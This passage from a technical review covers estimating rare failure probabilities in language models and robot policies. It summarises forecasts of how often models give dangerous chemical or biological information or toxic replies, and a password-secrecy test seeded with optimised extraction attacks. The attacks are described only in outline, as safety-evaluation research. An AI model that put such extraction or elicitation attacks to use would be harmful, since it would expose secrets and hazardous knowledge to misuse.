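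*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At one in a billion, plain sampling would need about 100 billion inputs for a 10% error. One extrapolation method, QLD, splits the model's internal activation for each input into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. The method first transforms the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, but they may still depend on each other, and if they do, the estimate is biased. In the introduction, drawing ten weather stations independently caused a similar error.

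In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over inputs instead. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a certain unwanted behaviour. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert p to the score −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 above.

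For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The line predicts that −ln p will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so one query in 100,000 should have a p of at least 0.02.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. Their straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal fit to all the scores. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal one in 72%. The test and forecast queries came from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues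 didn't study what happens when users start asking different things.

Even without such a change, the test set may lack a rare type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. They also built a test in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a test set without attacks describes only the ordinary prompts, much as a fit to a record without jumps describes only the slow build-ups.

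Their remedy is to change the model under test. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictably dangerous, they use only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score. On new passwords, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a grid navigation task with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary training on reward. A version that changes the model as little as possible gave a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

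This idea could carry over to a robot's policy, since retraining the policy changes how it fails. Applying it to a learned simulator would be a mistake, because the simulator's tail would become easier to extrapolate while the real system's tail stayed the same. Schwarzer and Niekum's method also needs training inputs on the scale of deployment, including samples of the rare types, so it can't prepare a model for a type of failure that nobody has thought to include.

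### Reporting the estimate

A single probability leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The table shows what a useful report might contain for an imaginary walking robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Body height drops below 30 cm |
| Horizon and start | Within two seconds, from a typical moment of walking indoors |
| Policy | Version 12, at the walking speeds used in offices |
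| Simulated probability and sampling error | 0.00001, give or take 10%, from 10 million rollouts at full noise |
| Evidence on model error | The same simulator design, trained on equally little data from a physics model, made falls 7 times too rare |
| Real trials | No falls in 3,000 independent trials, so below 0.001 with 95% confidence |
| Largest event checked against reality | Tilts up to 20 degrees, seen in 30 real trials, occur at about the right rate |

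Sampling error and model error need separate entries, because more rollouts reduce only the first. The factor of 7 suggests how large the model error is likely to be but doesn't bound it, since the real robot may fail in ways that the physics model doesn't include. Disagreement within an ensemble can't replace such a test. In the legged-robot audit, the real errors were many times larger than the disagreement.

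The last entry shows where the extrapolation begins. In the example, falls start well beyond 20 degrees, so the figure of 0.00001 depends on behaviour that nobody has compared with the real robot. The real trials alone are enough if one fall in 1,000 two-second stretches is tolerable. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a fall, or a way to test the larger tilts directly.
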